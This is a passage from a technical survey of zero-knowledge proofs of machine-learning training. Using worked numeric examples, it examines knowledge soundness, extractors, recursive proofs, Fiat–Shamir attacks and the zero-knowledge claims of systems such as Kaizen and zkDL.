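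Ceilings keep the trainer from overusing a category, but they force it to include one only if the other ceilings leave it no alternative. If A and B belong to different categories with a ceiling of 2 each, a trainer with two steps can use A twice and leave B out. With a ceiling of 1 each, it must use both, though it can still choose the order. The ceilings in the experiments add up to 15,600 examples, but the epoch used for the timings has 10,000 steps with 64 examples each, which requires 640,000. Either most examples belonged to no category or the two figures describe different runs. Akgül and colleagues report no quota violations, but their software aborts when one occurs, so no finished proof could have contained any.

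The sampler has two modes. In the public mode, the trainer publishes a seed, and the verifier uses it to recompute which dataset positions each batch used. The trainer then shows that the leaves at those positions belong to the tree that $c_D$ commits to. In the private mode, the positions stay in the witness, and the trainer proves in zero knowledge that the examples come from the tree and respect the quotas.

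The private mode gives a much weaker guarantee about how the trainer chose the batches. The sampler starts from a random value that the trainer never reveals and need not commit to before training. Even if the proof checks that the batches follow from this value, the trainer can try many values. If the proof checks only membership and quotas, which is all the mode's description requires, the trainer can select the batches by hand.

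### Which claims have a proof

Akgül and colleagues do not state a theorem for their protocol. They claim in prose that if the verifier accepts, then, except with negligible probability, suitable batches, intermediate values and optimiser states exist. Existence is too weak here, as it was with the hash collisions discussed earlier, and the claim needs knowledge soundness to be meaningful.

Existing theory supports the protocol's components. Merkle trees are binding if nobody can find hash collisions, and standard proof systems of the kind the protocol uses have their own security theorems. The protocol may well inherit knowledge soundness from these components, but Akgül and colleagues construct no extractor for the combined proof, which merges thousands of single-step proofs. They also assert, without a formal argument, that the proof enforces the whole manifest.

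The zero-knowledge claim has the same status. It is supported by an experiment in which a classifier trained to guess which examples were in a hidden batch did no better than chance. The experiment shows that one attack failed, but proving zero knowledge requires a simulator.

A version for federated learning, in which many clients train on their own data, has an even weaker guarantee because the coordinator checks only some of the steps. Akgül and colleagues report that checking 5 percent of steps detected an altered learning rate with more than 95 percent probability within two rounds. The detection rate depends on how many steps the client alters. If the coordinator checks each step independently with 5 percent probability, it has a 5 percent chance of catching a client who alters one step, and the chance reaches 95 percent at about 59 altered steps.

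### Small errors at every step

The soundness claim also allows each step to be slightly wrong. Language models repeatedly use softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. Akgül and colleagues replace it with an approximation whose error may reach 0.003 by default. They add an allowance for rounding and accept each new weight if it lies within the total tolerance $\tau$ of the correct update:

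$$w_t = \mathrm{Update}(w_{t-1}, B_t; h) + e_t, \qquad |e_t| \le \tau.$$

In the running example, the step on B multiplies any earlier error by 0.6, so the final weight is $0.52 + 0.6\,e_1 + e_2$. With $\tau = 0.05$, the proof accepts any final weight from 0.44 to 0.60, including 0.56, which is the result of taking the steps in the opposite order.

In general, suppose that a correct update enlarges the distance between two sets of weights by a factor of at most $L$. The error after $T$ steps is then at most

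$$\tau\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}).$$

If $L$ is 0.9, as for repeated steps on A, the total error never exceeds $10\tau$. If $L$ is 1, it can reach $T\tau$. With $\tau = 0.003$ and 10,000 steps, that is 30, while most weights in a language model are well below 1. If $L$ is 1.001, the bound for the same $\tau$ and number of steps exceeds 65,000. Rounding errors from honest training partly cancel and stay far below these limits, but a cheating trainer can choose every error to push in the same direction.

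A tolerance of this size may be too loose even for a single step. LoRA learning rates are often around 0.0001, and AdamW typically moves a weight by about that much per step. A check that permits an error of 0.003 would then accept a step in the wrong direction.

Akgül and colleagues reply that nobody can exploit the tolerance because the proof enforces the bound at each step and links the steps by hashes. But the hashes only ensure that each step starts from the previous result, including its error, and do not limit the total error across steps. Fang and colleagues exploited the same kind of tolerance in proof of learning.

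The safest remedy is to allow no tolerance and make the approximate softmax and the rounding rule part of the algorithm, as Garg and colleagues did with their activation function, so that every step has exactly one correct result. In tests by Akgül and colleagues, the approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent. A statement that keeps a tolerance must bound the distance between the committed model and the exact result of the whole run. This requires proving a bound on $L$, which is hard for deep networks.

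### Where the records came from

A commitment fixes the contents of the records but doesn't establish where they came from. A trainer can commit to stolen data, train on it correctly and produce a valid proof. In the protocol of Akgül and colleagues, the leaves include a source and a licence, but the trainer writes these labels and no source signs them. A stolen medical record labelled as openly licensed general text would satisfy every quota.

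Signatures by the source, which Garg and colleagues suggested for foundation-model features, address this directly. Some cameras already sign each photograph under an industry standard called C2PA. Balan and colleagues explain that the signature covers the original file but is no longer valid for the decompressed, resized and rescaled version used in training, so the trainer must also prove the conversion. An early system took about five minutes to do this for an image of 128 by 128 pixels. Later ones are much faster, but Balan and colleagues found few proofs for the other steps between raw and training data, such as filtering a large collection. A signature also shows only that a source vouched for a record, not that the source permitted its use in training. C2PA lets creators attach that permission separately.

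Alternatively, the source can commit to a list of authorised records, and the trainer proves that every record it used is on the list. The source can then withdraw a record by publishing a new list, which is harder to do with signatures it has already issued. Sharma describes a protocol that applies this idea to whole collections and links a fine-tuned model's answers to authorised data. The protocol does not check individual training steps or determine whether the trainer used a particular record.

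Signatures and authorised lists suit a trainer who wants to show that its data is clean. Sharma's own protocol, developed at Delft, is for an owner who suspects theft, such as the bank mentioned earlier. Before training, the bank commits to its records on a dated public ledger using a zero-knowledge set, which lets it prove whether an item is in the set without revealing the other items. The trainer also publishes a commitment to each of its own records before training. Both parties compute these commitments by the same formula, without a random string, so equal records have equal commitments. For each of the trainer's commitments, the bank proves whether it is in the bank's set, and the auditor obtains the exact list of shared records. In tests, the protocol found every shared record and made no false matches.

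However, exact matching is easy to evade. If a trainer changes a customer's balance by one cent, the record's commitment changes and the record drops out of the overlap. An empty overlap shows only that no committed record is identical to one of the bank's, though Sharma interprets it as proof that the trainer used none of the bank's data.

The missing random string also weakens privacy, because anyone who can guess a customer's full record can compute its commitment and look for it in the trainer's public list. Sharma's zero-knowledge theorem does not rule this out, because its simulator receives the commitments as public input, whereas the simulator of Garg and colleagues has to produce them itself. A bank that publishes its commitments after the trainer does could also copy the trainer's commitments into its own set and claim an overlap with records it has never seen.

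The overlap also concerns the committed dataset, not the records that influenced the model. For each step, the trainer commits to a hidden list that should contain a 1 for every record in the batch and a 0 for every other record. The auditor's algorithm does not check that the entries are 0 or 1, or that they add up to the batch size. A trainer could enter 0 for a shared record at every step, so that the record has no effect on the model. The trainer could also enter 3.5 for A in the running example. The first step would then give $0.1 \cdot 3.5 \cdot 2 = 0.70$, as if the trainer could choose the learning rate freely. Checking that $b(b-1) = 0$ for every entry $b$, and checking the sum of the entries, would rule this out.

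## Proving knowledge of the data and the whole run: Kaizen, 2024

A customer who accepts a proof of training wants assurance that the trainer has a dataset that opens the commitment $c_D$. Ordinary soundness doesn't provide this, because a perfectly hiding commitment has an opening to every value (see the first section).

A Pedersen commitment is a common type of perfectly hiding commitment. It stores a message $m$ and a random number $r$ as $g^m h^r$, where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a group in which nobody can feasibly work out an exponent from a power. Since $h = g^a$ for some number $a$, the commitment equals $g^{m + ar}$. Suppose $a = 6$ and the trainer commits to the weight 0.52, written as 52, with $r = 10$. The exponent is 52 + 60 = 112. The message 70 with $r = 7$ gives the same commitment, because 70 + 42 = 112, but nobody can find that 7 without knowing $a$.

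Any two such commitments $c_D$ and $c_T$ therefore form a true statement. For any dataset, some random strings open $c_D$ to that dataset and $c_T$ to the weights the algorithm produces from it. Publishing the model doesn't help much, because if the trainer announces the weight 0.70, a suitable dataset exists (A together with the point (2, 2.9), as in the earlier forgery), and $c_D$ has an opening to it.

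Hashes have the same problem, because on average $2^{7{,}999{,}744}$ one-megabyte files share each 256-bit hash. Requiring that the model trained on the file also match a given hash still leaves about $2^{7{,}999{,}488}$ candidates. Soundness would be more meaningful if the commitment had only one possible opening, but such a commitment would have to be at least as long as the dataset, since there are fewer short strings than possible datasets.

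### The definition of knowledge soundness

Let $\varepsilon(x)$ be the probability that a prover $P^*$ makes the verifier accept the statement $x$. A proof system for a relation $R$ has knowledge soundness with *knowledge error* $\kappa$ if there is an extractor $E$ and a polynomial $p$ such that, for every $x$ and every $P^*$ with $\varepsilon(x) > \kappa(x)$, the extractor $E^{P^*}(x)$ outputs a witness $w$ with

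$$(x, w) \in R \quad \text{in expected time at most} \quad \frac{p(|x|)}{\varepsilon(x) - \kappa(x)}.$$

The notation $E^{P^*}$ means the extractor can run the prover as a program. For arguments, the condition applies only to provers with feasible computing power, and the extractor may fail with negligible probability. The *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, gives a simpler version in which the extractor must succeed at least as often as the prover.

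The knowledge error $\kappa$ is the success rate a prover can reach by luck. In the toy protocol from the first section, the trainer commits to the weights 0, 0.2 and 0.52, and the verifier checks one of the two steps. A trainer with one false step has no witness but passes half the time, so $\kappa = 1/2$. A trainer who passes more than half the time must be able to answer both challenges, and the two answers together contain the whole run.

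With 1,000 steps and one check, $\kappa$ is 0.999. Each additional random check lowers it only slightly, so reaching $2^{-128}$ would take about 89,000 checks. Proving all 1,000 steps takes less work, so sampling makes little sense for a protocol designed for negligible error.

For the training relation set out earlier, the extractor must output:

- the dataset $D$ in its committed order, with the random string that opens $c_D$;
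- the seed $s$, if it is private, with its opening;
- the initial and final weights, with their openings;
- any other value that the trainer was free to choose, such as the rounding masks in Garg and colleagues' protocol or the errors that Akgül and colleagues tolerate at each step.

If these values determine the training trace, the extractor need not output the trace, because anyone can recompute it. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) proves training for XGBoost, which builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The witness consists of the model, the dataset and the two openings. This would not be enough for ordinary XGBoost, because its floating-point results vary with the hardware and compiler, so there is no unique trace to recompute. The paper therefore introduces a fixed-point version, whose accuracy stayed within 1 percent of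 the original in the paper's tests.

An extractor recovers values that satisfy the equations in the proof, which may be weaker than the relation the designers had in mind. In the running example, the step on B adds 0.1 × 3.2 to the weight, and the program cuts the integer product 3200 back to 32. A proof can express the cut as

$$3200 = 100\,q + e, \qquad 0 \le e < 100,$$

which forces $q = 32$. If the proof leaves out the range check on $e$, the trainer can enter $q = 50$ and $e = -1800$, and the new weight is 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70. The extractor would then faithfully recover a trace that no run of the algorithm could produce. Melissaris and colleagues report gaps of this type in earlier proofs of training and inference, where a cheating trainer could make numbers wrap around in the finite field. Their remedy is a set of checked procedures for comparison, division and truncation, with range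 checks on the whole trace.

With an extractor, the definition also covers a trainer who makes $c_D$ itself, which Garg and colleagues' soundness game does not. (A study of July 2026, covered below, uses a relaxed form of the property.)

The binding property then ensures that separate proofs about the same commitment concern the same data. Suppose a lender proves to an auditor that the data in $c_D$ represent every group of customers, and later proves that it trained on the data in $c_D$. If extraction from the two proofs gave different datasets, the lender would have two openings of one commitment, which binding rules out. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026), a framework for federated learning, relies on the same two properties to ensure that a client's proof concerns the data the client committed to.

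### Rewinding, and extraction in a single run

Claus Schnorr's protocol for proving knowledge of an exponent is the standard illustration of an extractor, and the *State of the Art Report* also uses it. The verifier has $y = g^x$, and the prover wants to show that it knows $x$. The prover picks a random $r$ and sends $g^r$. The verifier sends a challenge $c$, the prover answers $s = r + cx$, and the verifier checks that $g^s = g^r \cdot y^c$.

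Let $x = 52$ and $r = 17$. The extractor runs the prover until it has sent $g^{17}$ and saves a copy of the program's state. It sends the challenge 3 and gets 17 + 156 = 173. It then restores the saved state, sends the challenge 5 and gets 17 + 260 = 277. Subtracting removes $r$:

$$x = \frac{277 - 173}{5 - 3} = 52.$$

Cryptographers call this *rewinding*. (The real protocol calculates modulo a large prime, so that a single answer gives nothing away.)

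Extracting a dataset this way takes many more runs. Short proofs often encode the data as the coefficients of a polynomial, and each run might yield the polynomial's value at one random point, so recovering a million coefficients would take a million runs. No extractor could recover the dataset from the text of one short proof, because a proof of one or two megabytes cannot contain a 100-megabyte dataset.

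A *straight-line* extractor runs the prover once and gets its information from another source. If the trainer commits with a Merkle tree, it must feed every record into the hash function. In a security proof that treats the hash function as an outside service, the extractor can operate that service and read the records as they arrive. Other security proofs use a knowledge assumption, which is that anyone who outputs group elements of a certain form must know how to build them. Melissaris and colleagues define security by comparison with an imaginary trusted party that receives whatever the prover commits to. Imitating that party in the security proof requires extracting the dataset from the prover's messages.

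A proof can let an extractor recover the witness and still reveal nothing to the verifier, because the extractor has powers that the verifier lacks. A real verifier sees 173 or 277 but never both with the same $r$, and one equation in two unknowns does not determine $x$. The simulator that establishes zero knowledge can also do something special. It can pick the challenge 3 and the answer 173 first and then calculate a first message that fits, $g^{173} \cdot y^{-3}$, without knowing $x$. A cheating prover in a live protocol cannot do this, because it has to send its first message before it sees the challenge.

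Rewinding can be dangerous if the trainer's own machines do it. A long proving job will probably save its state in case of a crash. If a server restarts from a saved state and reuses $r$ under a new challenge, anyone who sees both answers can recover the secret with the extractor's subtraction. The trainer has to draw new randomness after a restart, or derive it from the secret and the message so that a changed message always changes $r$.

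### A proof for each iteration

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended proofs of training from logistic regression to deep networks. In its system, Kaizen, the trainer proves each iteration of minibatch gradient descent and combines the proofs recursively. After every iteration, the trainer can publish a commitment to the current weights with one short proof that covers all iterations so far.

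The proof for an iteration uses the *sumcheck* protocol, which lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the running example puts both points in one batch, at weight 0.2. The prediction errors are −1.8 for A and −1.6 for B, the $x$ values are 1 and 2, and the gradients add up to −1.8 − 3.2 = −5. The trainer draws a line through each pair of values, with A at position 0 and B at position 1:

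$$e(z) = -1.8 + 0.2z, \qquad x(z) = 1 + z.$$

Their product is $g(z) = -1.8 - 1.6z + 0.2z^2$. The trainer sends $g$, and the verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = -5$. The verifier then picks a random position, say 3, and calculates $g(3) = -4.8$. The trainer must show that the two lines have the values $e(3) = -1.2$ and $x(3) = 4$, whose product is also −4.8.

A trainer who claims a wrong sum must send a quadratic that differs from the correct one, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. If the verifier picks one of $p$ field elements at random, the wrong sum goes undetected with probability at most $2/p$. For a batch of $2^\ell$ examples, the protocol repeats this for each of $\ell$ variables, halving the number of terms in the sum each time.

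This leaves a claim about each line at one point. The value $x(3)$ comes from the dataset, so the trainer proves it against $c_D$. The value $e(3)$ comes from an earlier stage of the calculation, and another sumcheck reduces it to a claim about the stage before. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, works backwards this way through every layer of a calculation until only claims about the committed inputs are left.

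Plain sumcheck hides nothing. The polynomial $g$ reveals the gradients of the two individual records, −1.8 and −3.2. The 2023 survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* warns designers about this. The usual fix adds random masking polynomials and commitments that hide their contents. Sharma used this fix when adapting the method to linear and logistic regression.

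### Linking the iterations

Cryptographers call the recursive part incrementally verifiable computation. Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriDP*, who apply it to training with privacy noise, write the computation as a repeated function

$$z_{k+1} = F(z_k, \omega_k),$$

where $z_k$ is the state after $k$ steps and $\omega_k$ is the private input to the next one. For training, $F$ is the update rule, and $\omega_k$ contains the batch, the weights and the openings. At each step the trainer proves two things together: that it knows an $\omega_k$ that leads from $z_k$ to $z_{k+1}$, and that it knows an accepted proof for $z_k$. The verifier checks only the last proof.

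If the state omits a value, the trainer can change it partway through the run. For example, if $z_k$ contains only the current model commitment, the trainer can take A from one dataset and the point (2, 2.9) from another, and reach 0.70 with two correct steps. The state must therefore include $c_D$, the commitments to the seed and the initial weights, and the settings, and $F$ must pass them on unchanged.

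It also needs a step counter. Abbaszadeh and colleagues say the trainer benefits from not having to fix the number of iterations in advance, which is true for someone who trains until the results are good enough. But a proof after every iteration also gives the trainer a certificate for every stopping point, so the verifier must compare the counter with a number of steps or a stopping rule agreed beforehand.

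Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, using batches of 16 images:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving time per iteration | 15 minutes |
| Proof size | 1.63 MB |
| Verification time | 130 milliseconds |

Kaizen's proof size and verification time do not depend on the number of iterations or the size of the dataset. Garg and colleagues' online proof grew by 765 KB with every batch, so it would be larger than Kaizen's after three batches, even though it covers a far simpler model. Some discussions of Kaizen quote other figures because the first version of *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, from February 2024, reported 22 minutes, 1.36 MB and 103 milliseconds.

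The trainer must still prove every iteration. According to Sharma, the images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training images. One pass in batches of 16 takes 3,125 iterations, and at 15 minutes each, the proofs would take more than a month if made one after another. Abbaszadeh and colleagues compare Kaizen with generic recursive proofs, which were 24 times slower. Li and Fan (2025) later reported in *SUMMER* 70.1 seconds per iteration for a recurrent network with 12 million parameters, with proofs of 165 KB. The architectures differ, so the timings aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that proving time per iteration is still falling.

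Sharma also reports that Kaizen commits to the training data with KZG commitments. These require a setup that generates a secret, which the participants must destroy. Anyone who kept it could open a commitment to values other than the original ones. Extraction would then no longer tie the trainer to one dataset, so a verifier has to trust that at least one setup participant was honest.

### Extraction through many layers

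Recursion requires knowledge soundness even if the verifier only cares whether the final weights are right. Each proof must show that the trainer has an accepted previous proof, and the security argument must be able to extract that previous proof. Claiming only that an accepted proof *exists* would be as empty as claiming that a dataset exists. Proofs much shorter than the computation they cover are normally sound only against attackers with limited computing power, which means that accepted proofs of false statements exist but are too hard to find.

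Suppose a prover outputs a final proof after 1,000 steps, and suppose that extraction takes two runs of whatever program made a proof. The extractor runs the prover twice and recovers step 1,000 together with the proof for step 999. To go back further, it needs a program that produces the proof for step 999. The only such program is the extractor it has just used, with the original prover inside. Running that twice means running the prover four times. The cost doubles with each layer, and reaching the first step takes

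$$2^{1000} \approx 10^{301}$$

runs. An extractor that needs this long proves nothing, because in that time it could break the commitments by brute force.

Arranging the proofs in a tree avoids the long chain. The trainer proves single steps separately and then merges neighbouring proofs in pairs. To merge two proofs, it proves that it knows both and that the first ends at the model commitment where the second begins. Ten levels of merging cover 1,024 steps, so the extractor reaches any given step with $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ runs. Recovering all the steps one by one takes about a million runs, which is feasible. Abbaszadeh and colleagues added an evaluation of tree-based recursion in their July 2024 version, and Li and Fan combine the proofs of individual steps with Merkle trees. A tree also lets many machines work on different branches at once.

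However, an extractor that recovers a large polynomial point by point needs many more than two runs per level. With 1,000 runs per level, a tree of depth ten requires $1000^{10} = 10^{30}$ runs, which is again infeasible. Merging 32 proofs at a time covers 1,024 steps in two levels and reduces this to a million runs, but each merged proof must then verify 32 others. Straight-line extraction would be the cleanest solution because it runs the prover only once, so the work for successive layers adds up instead of multiplying.

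Lucky guesses, by contrast, hardly matter. If each proof has an error of $2^{-128}$, a thousand proofs together have an error below $2^{-118}$.

A chain of 1,000 proofs may be secure even though the standard argument fails to establish it, since none of these run counts describes an attack. Designers of deep recursion commonly assume that extraction works at any depth. A verifier should treat this as a separate assumption from the hardness of breaking the commitments.

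### The hash function inside the circuit

Recursion also depends on a step that theorems about a single layer don't cover. The proofs use the Fiat–Shamir transform, so checking a proof requires recomputing its challenges with a hash function. To prove that it knows an accepted proof, the trainer must encode this whole check, including the hash function, in the circuit (the system of equations that the next proof covers).

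But the usual security argument for Fiat–Shamir works in the *random oracle model*, which replaces the hash function with a truly random function that everyone can query. Nobody can write that function down, so it cannot go into a circuit. Designers therefore argue security with the ideal function, swap in a real hash function and assume that knowledge soundness survives the swap. Then they build the next layer on top. The straight-line extractor that reads records from hash queries no longer works here either, because ordinary code has replaced the random function it was supposed to operate.

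In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) attack a standard protocol based on GKR, the family to which Kaizen's proofs for single iterations belong. The protocol is secure with an ideal hash function, but for every real hash function they construct a circuit for which a cheating prover can generate an accepted proof of a false statement. The assumption had long looked safe because, as the paper points out, the only protocols known to fail this way had been designed to fail.

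The attack uses an unusual circuit whose design depends on the hash function. Roughly, a computation that can evaluate the hash function can predict a challenge that was supposed to be unpredictable. The attack breaks *adaptive* soundness, which concerns a prover who may choose the false statement while constructing the proof. It does not forge a proof for an arbitrary circuit that someone else has fixed.

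The 2025 attack works even against the strong form of the Fiat-Shamir transform, which hashes both the statement and the prover's message. The forum post *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* distinguishes this from a weak form, which hashes only the prover's message. The weak form is unsafe because, in Schnorr's protocol, a prover who knows the challenge before fixing $y$ can choose an answer first and solve for a $y$ that fits. The strong form prevents this.

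Reactions centered on how much it matters that the attack's circuit is artificial. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)*, calls the attack real "albeit wildly contrived". He still takes it seriously, and in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) he warns that ideal models can create confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in practice. Both points seem relevant to training. Ordinary gradient descent on a public architecture does not contain a hash function, and the trainer does not choose the circuit, so the attack does not help such a trainer.

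This changes if the trainer supplies part of the program, such as its own preprocessing code or loss function. A verifier who accepts that code unread lets the trainer shape the circuit. Recursive proofs are a harder case because their circuits must evaluate the hash function to check the previous proof. They therefore cannot block this line of attack as a single-layer proof could, by using a hash function too complex for the circuit to evaluate. Still, Khovratovich and colleagues' result does not by itself break a recursive proof of gradient descent, and Green's *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* describes recursion as important but not immediately relevant to the attack.

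### What a trainer who knows the witness may not have done

If all the assumptions hold and the extractor works, the verifier can conclude that whoever produced the proof had the data, the seed and the weights, but not that this party trained the model. A contractor could have run the training and handed over the files. The prover does need the intermediate values of the run, but anyone with the data and the seed can recompute them at any time after someone else has found a good model.

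The proof also does not show that only the prover has the data. An employee who leaves with a copy of the disk knows the same witness as the company and can produce an equally valid proof. A dated commitment helps establish who had the data first, but a thief who publishes one before the owner does would have the earlier date.

The verifier cannot even conclude that the person presenting the proof knows anything, because a non-interactive proof is a file that anyone with a copy can send to another verifier. This does not contradict knowledge soundness, whose usual definition considers a prover without access to other people's proofs. The extractor would fail on a copyist because, when it rewinds the copyist's program and changes the hash function's outputs, the copied proof stops working and the copyist cannot make another. Interactive proofs have a similar weakness, because an impostor can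 pass the verifier's challenges to the real trainer and relay the answers.

Someone who copies a proof can also change it. In the Schnorr example, a stranger sees the messages $g^{17}$, 3 and 173, which prove knowledge of 52. The stranger multiplies $y = g^{52}$ by $g^{18}$ to get $g^{70}$, and adds 3 × 18 = 54 to the answer to get 227. Since 227 = 17 + 3 × 70, the new answer passes the check for an exponent of 70, although the stranger knows neither 52 nor 70. Hashing $y$ into the challenge prevents this trick, because changing $y$ changes the challenge, but other proof systems have other parts that one can alter.

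*Simulation extractability* excludes such alterations. The definition lets an adversary request proofs of any statements, including false ones, and the simulator makes these proofs without a witness. If the adversary then presents an accepted proof that it did not receive, the extractor must recover a witness from it. In the strong version, a new proof of a statement the adversary already asked about counts as a forgery if the adversary has no witness. The weak version requires the statement to be new, so it allows someone to rework a proof into a different proof of the same statement.

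Even the strong version does not rule out exact copies, because it covers only proofs that the copyist did not receive. To prevent this, the trainer includes in the statement its identity, the purpose of the proof, and a date or a number chosen by the verifier. A copied proof then carries the original trainer's identity. Replacing that identity creates a new statement, and simulation extractability implies that only someone with a witness can prove it. The verifier must still check that the presenter is the party named, for example by asking for a signature.

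George and colleagues build the context into their statements, each of which contains the client's identity, the round, the policy, the current model and the commitments. The aggregator rejects any message whose context does not match the current round, and any second message from the same client. Authenticated channels link each message to its sender. They require knowledge soundness but not simulation extractability, and their threat model excludes collusion between clients and the server. A system that publishes its proofs needs simulation extractability, because attackers can study those proofs before making their own.

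Including an identity in the statement identifies who vouches for a proof, but in a dispute between the company and its former employee, each could still produce a valid proof under their own name for the same data and model.

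## What the verifier learns and does not learn: zkDL and ZkAudit, 2023 and 2024

Knowledge soundness protects the verifier from the trainer, but the trainer also needs protection. A bank, for example, won't prove anything about its training run if the proof reveals its customers' records. Zero knowledge requires a simulator that can imitate the proof without the witness. The verifier may learn anything the simulator receives as input, so a trainer can start with the list of those inputs to find out what a proof reveals.

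### The real and ideal experiments

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presented a proof of training for neural networks the year before Kaizen. The trainer might be an AI company and the verifier a government agency. They agree beforehand on the network's structure, the number of training steps, the optimisation algorithm and the learning rates. The trainer then commits to its data, its weights and many intermediate values, and proves that it calculated the weights and intermediate values correctly.

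The zero-knowledge theorem compares two experiments. Both use public parameters $\mathsf{pp}$, the group elements needed for Pedersen commitments.

$$
\begin{array}{ll}
\textbf{Real} & \textbf{Ideal}\\
\mathsf{com} \leftarrow \mathsf{Commit}(X \,\|\, y \,\|\, W_{\mathrm{init}};\ \mathsf{pp}) & \mathsf{com} \leftarrow \mathcal{S}_1(1^\lambda;\ \mathsf{pp})\\
\pi \leftarrow \mathsf{Prove}(\mathsf{com};\ \mathsf{pp}) & \pi \leftarrow \mathcal{S}_2^{\mathcal{O}}(\mathsf{com};\ \mathsf{pp})\\
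\text{output } (\mathsf{com}, \pi) & \text{output } (\mathsf{com}, \pi)
\end{array}
$$

Here $X$ contains the inputs, $y$ the labels and $W_{\mathrm{init}}$ the initial weights. In the running example, $X$ is (1, 2), $y$ is (2, 2) and $W_{\mathrm{init}}$ is 0. The real $\mathsf{Commit}$ also runs the training and commits to the tensors (arrays of numbers) that the training produces.

The simulator has two parts, $\mathcal{S}_1$ for the commitments and $\mathcal{S}_2$ for the proof, and neither receives the data or the weights. $\mathcal{S}_2$ can query an oracle $\mathcal{O}$, which returns only whether the training was correct. The protocol is zero-knowledge if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the real output from the ideal one. The verifier then learns only whether the training was correct, a single bit that is always "yes" for an honest trainer.

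The theorem does not state that $\mathcal{S}_1$ needs the network's structure, the batch size and the number of steps as input. $\mathcal{S}_1$ uses them to produce as many commitments as the real trainer, and of the same sizes. The verifier knows them too.

### How the simulator imitates a proof

A zkDL transcript consists of commitments, sumcheck messages, and proofs that a committed tensor has a certain value at a position the verifier chose.

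$\mathcal{S}_1$ simulates the commitments by committing to zeros. Because Pedersen commitments are perfectly hiding, these have the same distribution as commitments to real data.

For the sumcheck messages, suppose the trainer must show that the gradients −1.8 and −3.2 from the previous section are the products of the prediction errors and the $x$ values. With A at position 0 and B at position 1, the gradients lie on the line $-1.8 - 1.4z$. Subtracting the product of the other two lines leaves

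$$h(z) = 0.2z - 0.2z^2,$$

and the verifier checks that $h(0) + h(1) = 0$. (The actual protocol gives each position a random weight so that errors at different positions cannot cancel.) Sending $h$ openly would reveal the number 0.2, which depends on the secret data.

The trainer therefore first commits to a random quadratic $m$ with $m(0) + m(1) = 0$. The verifier replies with a random number $\rho$, and the trainer sends $q(z) = \rho h(z) + m(z)$. Since $m$ is random, $q$ is equally likely to be any quadratic whose values at 0 and 1 add to zero. The simulator doesn't know $h$, but it can draw such a quadratic at random and get exactly the same distribution. A cheating trainer can't use $m$ to cancel a false sum in $h$, because it must commit to $m$ before it sees $\rho$.

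For the last kind of content, the simulator works backwards from the answer, as it did in Schnorr's protocol.

Cryptographers show that the whole imitation works by replacing one kind of content at a time. Starting from a real transcript, they replace the sumcheck messages, then the proofs about committed values, and finally the commitments. The commitments come last because the real proofs need real openings. An algorithm that could tell the first transcript from the last could also tell apart two neighbouring versions, and so break the guarantee of one component.

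Sun and colleagues only sketch this argument. They combine a simulator for each component and rely on the simulators' randomness being independent. But the components share values, since a sumcheck ends in a claim that the next proof must confirm. Sun and colleagues do not explain how the simulators keep these shared values consistent.

The sketch also gives the simulator an input the theorem does not allow, the value of a committed tensor at the verifier's position. For example, the line through the $x$ values 1 and 2 has the value $-2 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 2 = 4$ at position 3. A verifier who received this 4 and already knew A's $x$ value could calculate B's. Known versions of sumcheck mask such values or send only commitments to them. The theorem assumes a zero-knowledge version, so the gap looks repairable.

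### Verifiers who choose their challenges

The verifier in zkDL is *semi-honest*, meaning it draws its challenges at random, as the protocol prescribes, but tries to learn what it can from the answers. *Honest-verifier zero knowledge* requires a simulator only for a verifier that follows the protocol, while *malicious-verifier zero knowledge* requires one for every feasible verifier, including one that picks its challenges to extract data.

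The difference matters for a common way of masking committed values. The trainer adds a term with a random factor $r$ to the line through the $x$ values:

$$x(z) = 1 + z + r\,z(1 - z).$$

The extra term must be zero at positions 0 and 1 so that it doesn't change the data. If $r = 10$ and the verifier picks position 3, it sees 4 − 60 = −56, which fits any pair of $x$ values. But a malicious verifier can pick position 0 and see 1, the $x$ value of A, so the mask fails the malicious-verifier definition. It satisfies the honest-verifier definition because an honest verifier choosing at random among $p$ field elements would pick 0 or 1 with probability only $2/p$.

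If the verifier commits to its challenges before the proof begins, it cannot adapt them to the trainer's messages, but it can still choose position 0. A joint coin toss also prevents the verifier from choosing the challenges. The Fiat–Shamir transform is simpler because a hash function supplies the challenges and the verifier sends nothing. The definition for XGBoost by Melissaris and colleagues requires protection against malicious verifiers.

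### One correct step

How much the verifier learns from the oracle's single bit depends on what "the training was correct" means. In their soundness theorem, Sun and colleagues prove that if the trainer gets any tensor operation wrong, the verifier accepts with only negligible probability. The theorem does not cover whether the batches come from one committed dataset.

For a single step with a hidden batch, correct operations mean very little. A trainer who wants to get from 0 to 0.70 can use the point (1, 7):

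$$0 - 0.1\,(0 - 7) \cdot 1 = 0.70.$$

The proof shows that some batch leads from the hidden old weight to the hidden new one. It doesn't show where the old weight came from, whether the point belongs to $c_D$, how many steps came before, or whether the next step starts from 0.70.

zkDL proves the steps in blocks. Within a block, the commitments tie each update to the weights before and after it. The protocol then makes new commitments for the next block, and its printed steps include no explicit comparison between the last weights of one block and the first weights of the next. A verifier who wants assurance about the whole run needs that comparison, along with a proof that every batch comes from the committed dataset.

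The reported speed of less than a second per step also depends on these blocks. For a network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64 images, proving one step alone took 6.2 seconds. In a block of 1,024 steps, the average fell to 0.86 seconds. Such a block covers slightly more than one pass through CIFAR-10, and proving it takes about 15 minutes, as long as Kaizen took for one iteration. However, Kaizen proves the training of a convolutional network and links every iteration to the one before.

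### ZkAudit: a proof of training followed by questions

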